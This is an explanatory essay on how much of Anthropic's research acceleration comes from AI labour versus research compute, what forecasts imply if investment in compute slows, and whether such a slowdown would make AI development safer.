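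An AI agent can suggest hundreds of experiments overnight, but someone still needs chips to run them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit for this reason. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have given them more compute to test their ideas, and that compute also sped up progress. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which

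progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grew in proportion, AI accounts for 55% of the 80% that METR attributed to it, or 44%, and additional compute accounts for the other 36%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, also reports the post's main weakness, which is that Tadepalli assumes extra compute costs the same however much Anthropic buys. If the price rises steeply as Anthropic buys more, it would have added less compute, and AI would account for a larger share.

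By the same equation, if a developer halved its research compute and nothing else changed, its software would improve at 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of the former pace. To compensate, AI would have to make the developer's researchers 76% more productive. That might take only a few months at the rate researchers' productivity has apparently been rising at Anthropic.

But AI agents that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute that runs these agents as a possible bottleneck, separate from the compute for experiments and for training. If agents did all the research, halving the chips available for research would halve both the labour and the experiments, and software would improve half as fast.

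Greenblatt's equation also assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the first, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so clever AI researchers could make progress with few chips. The second accounts for the growth in the size of frontier experiments, and in it labour and compute are more like complements, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. The data were too poor to settle which model is right.

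METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could be fully building its own successors within a year if the trend continues. But Anthropic has had plenty of money for compute, and Tadepalli thinks this is why METR saw no compute shortage. One Anthropic researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". A company that could no longer buy more chips would probably be limited by compute much sooner.

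Automated research therefore makes developers less dependent on current customers. It gives them a reason to protect research when sales fall and a better argument for investors to fund them. But they still need money from elsewhere to pay for chips until the research leads to something they can sell.

### What forecasts say about a slowdown in investment

Whitfill and colleagues offer the clearest forecast. They measure AI capabilities by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled every seven months.

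They combined this trend with OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. On that path, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029, and an 80% success rate is delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them would happen after the slowdown begins.

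A slowdown that began now would have an earlier effect. A working month is about 21 times as long as a working day, so going from day-long to month-long tasks takes about 4.4 doublings in task length. At seven months per doubling, that would take about two and a half years. If compute grew half as fast from the start, it would take about five years.

These forecasts assume that research labour is never the constraint, and they rule out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that assumption look less safe than it did in November 2025. But the forecasts may still be roughly correct if Tadepalli is right that research compute explains much of the acceleration.

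Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow even if demand stays strong. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Quadrupling it every year would then require capital spending to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop around 2029, because developers can keep training new models with the compute they have. Weak demand would make compute growth slow sooner.

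Forecasters in 2025 thought AI research was unlikely to overcome these limits. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, gave 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected any speed-up to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training. Anthropic's doubling in 2026 is on a different measure but suggests these odds were too low.

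These forecasts all start from a change in compute, and none considers a fall in consumer spending by itself. A loss of subscribers would affect capabilities only as far as it changed how much compute developers bought.

### Would a slowdown make AI safer?

A slower race would give safety researchers and governments more time. In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking developers to pause training more powerful models for at least six months and work on safety rules. Mowshowitz writes that "we are running out of time" and that developers could choose to stop. If AI is close to building its own successors, even one extra year could be very valuable.

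Unlike an agreed pause, a shortage of money would leave developers competing, and safety research might be one of the first things they cut. OpenAI was growing quickly in 2024, yet Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling very capable AI, said when he resigned that year that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Safety research outside these companies could also lose funding, because some of its largest donors have much of their wealth in AI companies.

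Sources also disagree about how a crash would affect politics. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* urges campaigners to organise in advance, because building a movement takes years. After a crash, developers would have less money for lobbying, and fewer investors would have a stake in their success. *What happens if we have another AI winter* warns that people might dismiss those who had raised concerns about AI as alarmists, and that new laws would become harder to pass for some years. A crash seems more likely to discredit those concerns if AI had disappointed people, and more likely to weaken developers' political influence if AI still worked well but had cost investors a fortune.

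Fewer developers might survive, which could make it easier for them to agree on safety rules and for governments to inspect them. But the survivors would probably include the richest technology companies, which would then face less competition. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain in the long term. If so, the remaining leaders might be in two rival countries and trust each other even less than American companies do now. China's gain would be smaller if its developers depend as heavily on American models as Second Thoughts argues.

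Cheap second-hand chips would help people outside the big companies, including safety researchers who can't afford much compute today, but also careless or malicious developers. If half of the important innovations need only eight good chips, a crash that put millions of them on the market could spread AI research to many more places and make it harder to supervise.

The slowdown might also end abruptly. Sam Altman argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner could be safer, partly because it would leave less unused compute for a sudden jump later. Suppose physical compute stays level for two years while efficiency keeps tripling each year, and developers catch up to their old path in the third year. Physical compute would then grow 125-fold that year and effective compute 375-fold, instead of the usual 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than twice the normal pace, and it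 would come after people had got used to slow progress.

A rebound that fast is unlikely if the chips don't exist yet. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, and chipmakers would need time to restore production they had cut. A shortfall that left finished data centres idle would be riskier. Similar slumps have happened in railways and telecoms. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko describes Britain's railway mania of the 1840s as the largest technology bubble in history relative to the economy. Investors lost heavily, but the tracks stayed in use. Chips age much faster than railway tracks, so a long slump would leave less useful hardware for a later boom.

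Developers could also keep improving their models out of public view. If customers bought less, a company might release fewer models and give more of its chips to its own AI researchers. The public would see AI improving slowly while the best internal models pulled further ahead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could judge this only because Anthropic had shared private data, and a developer under financial pressure might be less willing to do that.
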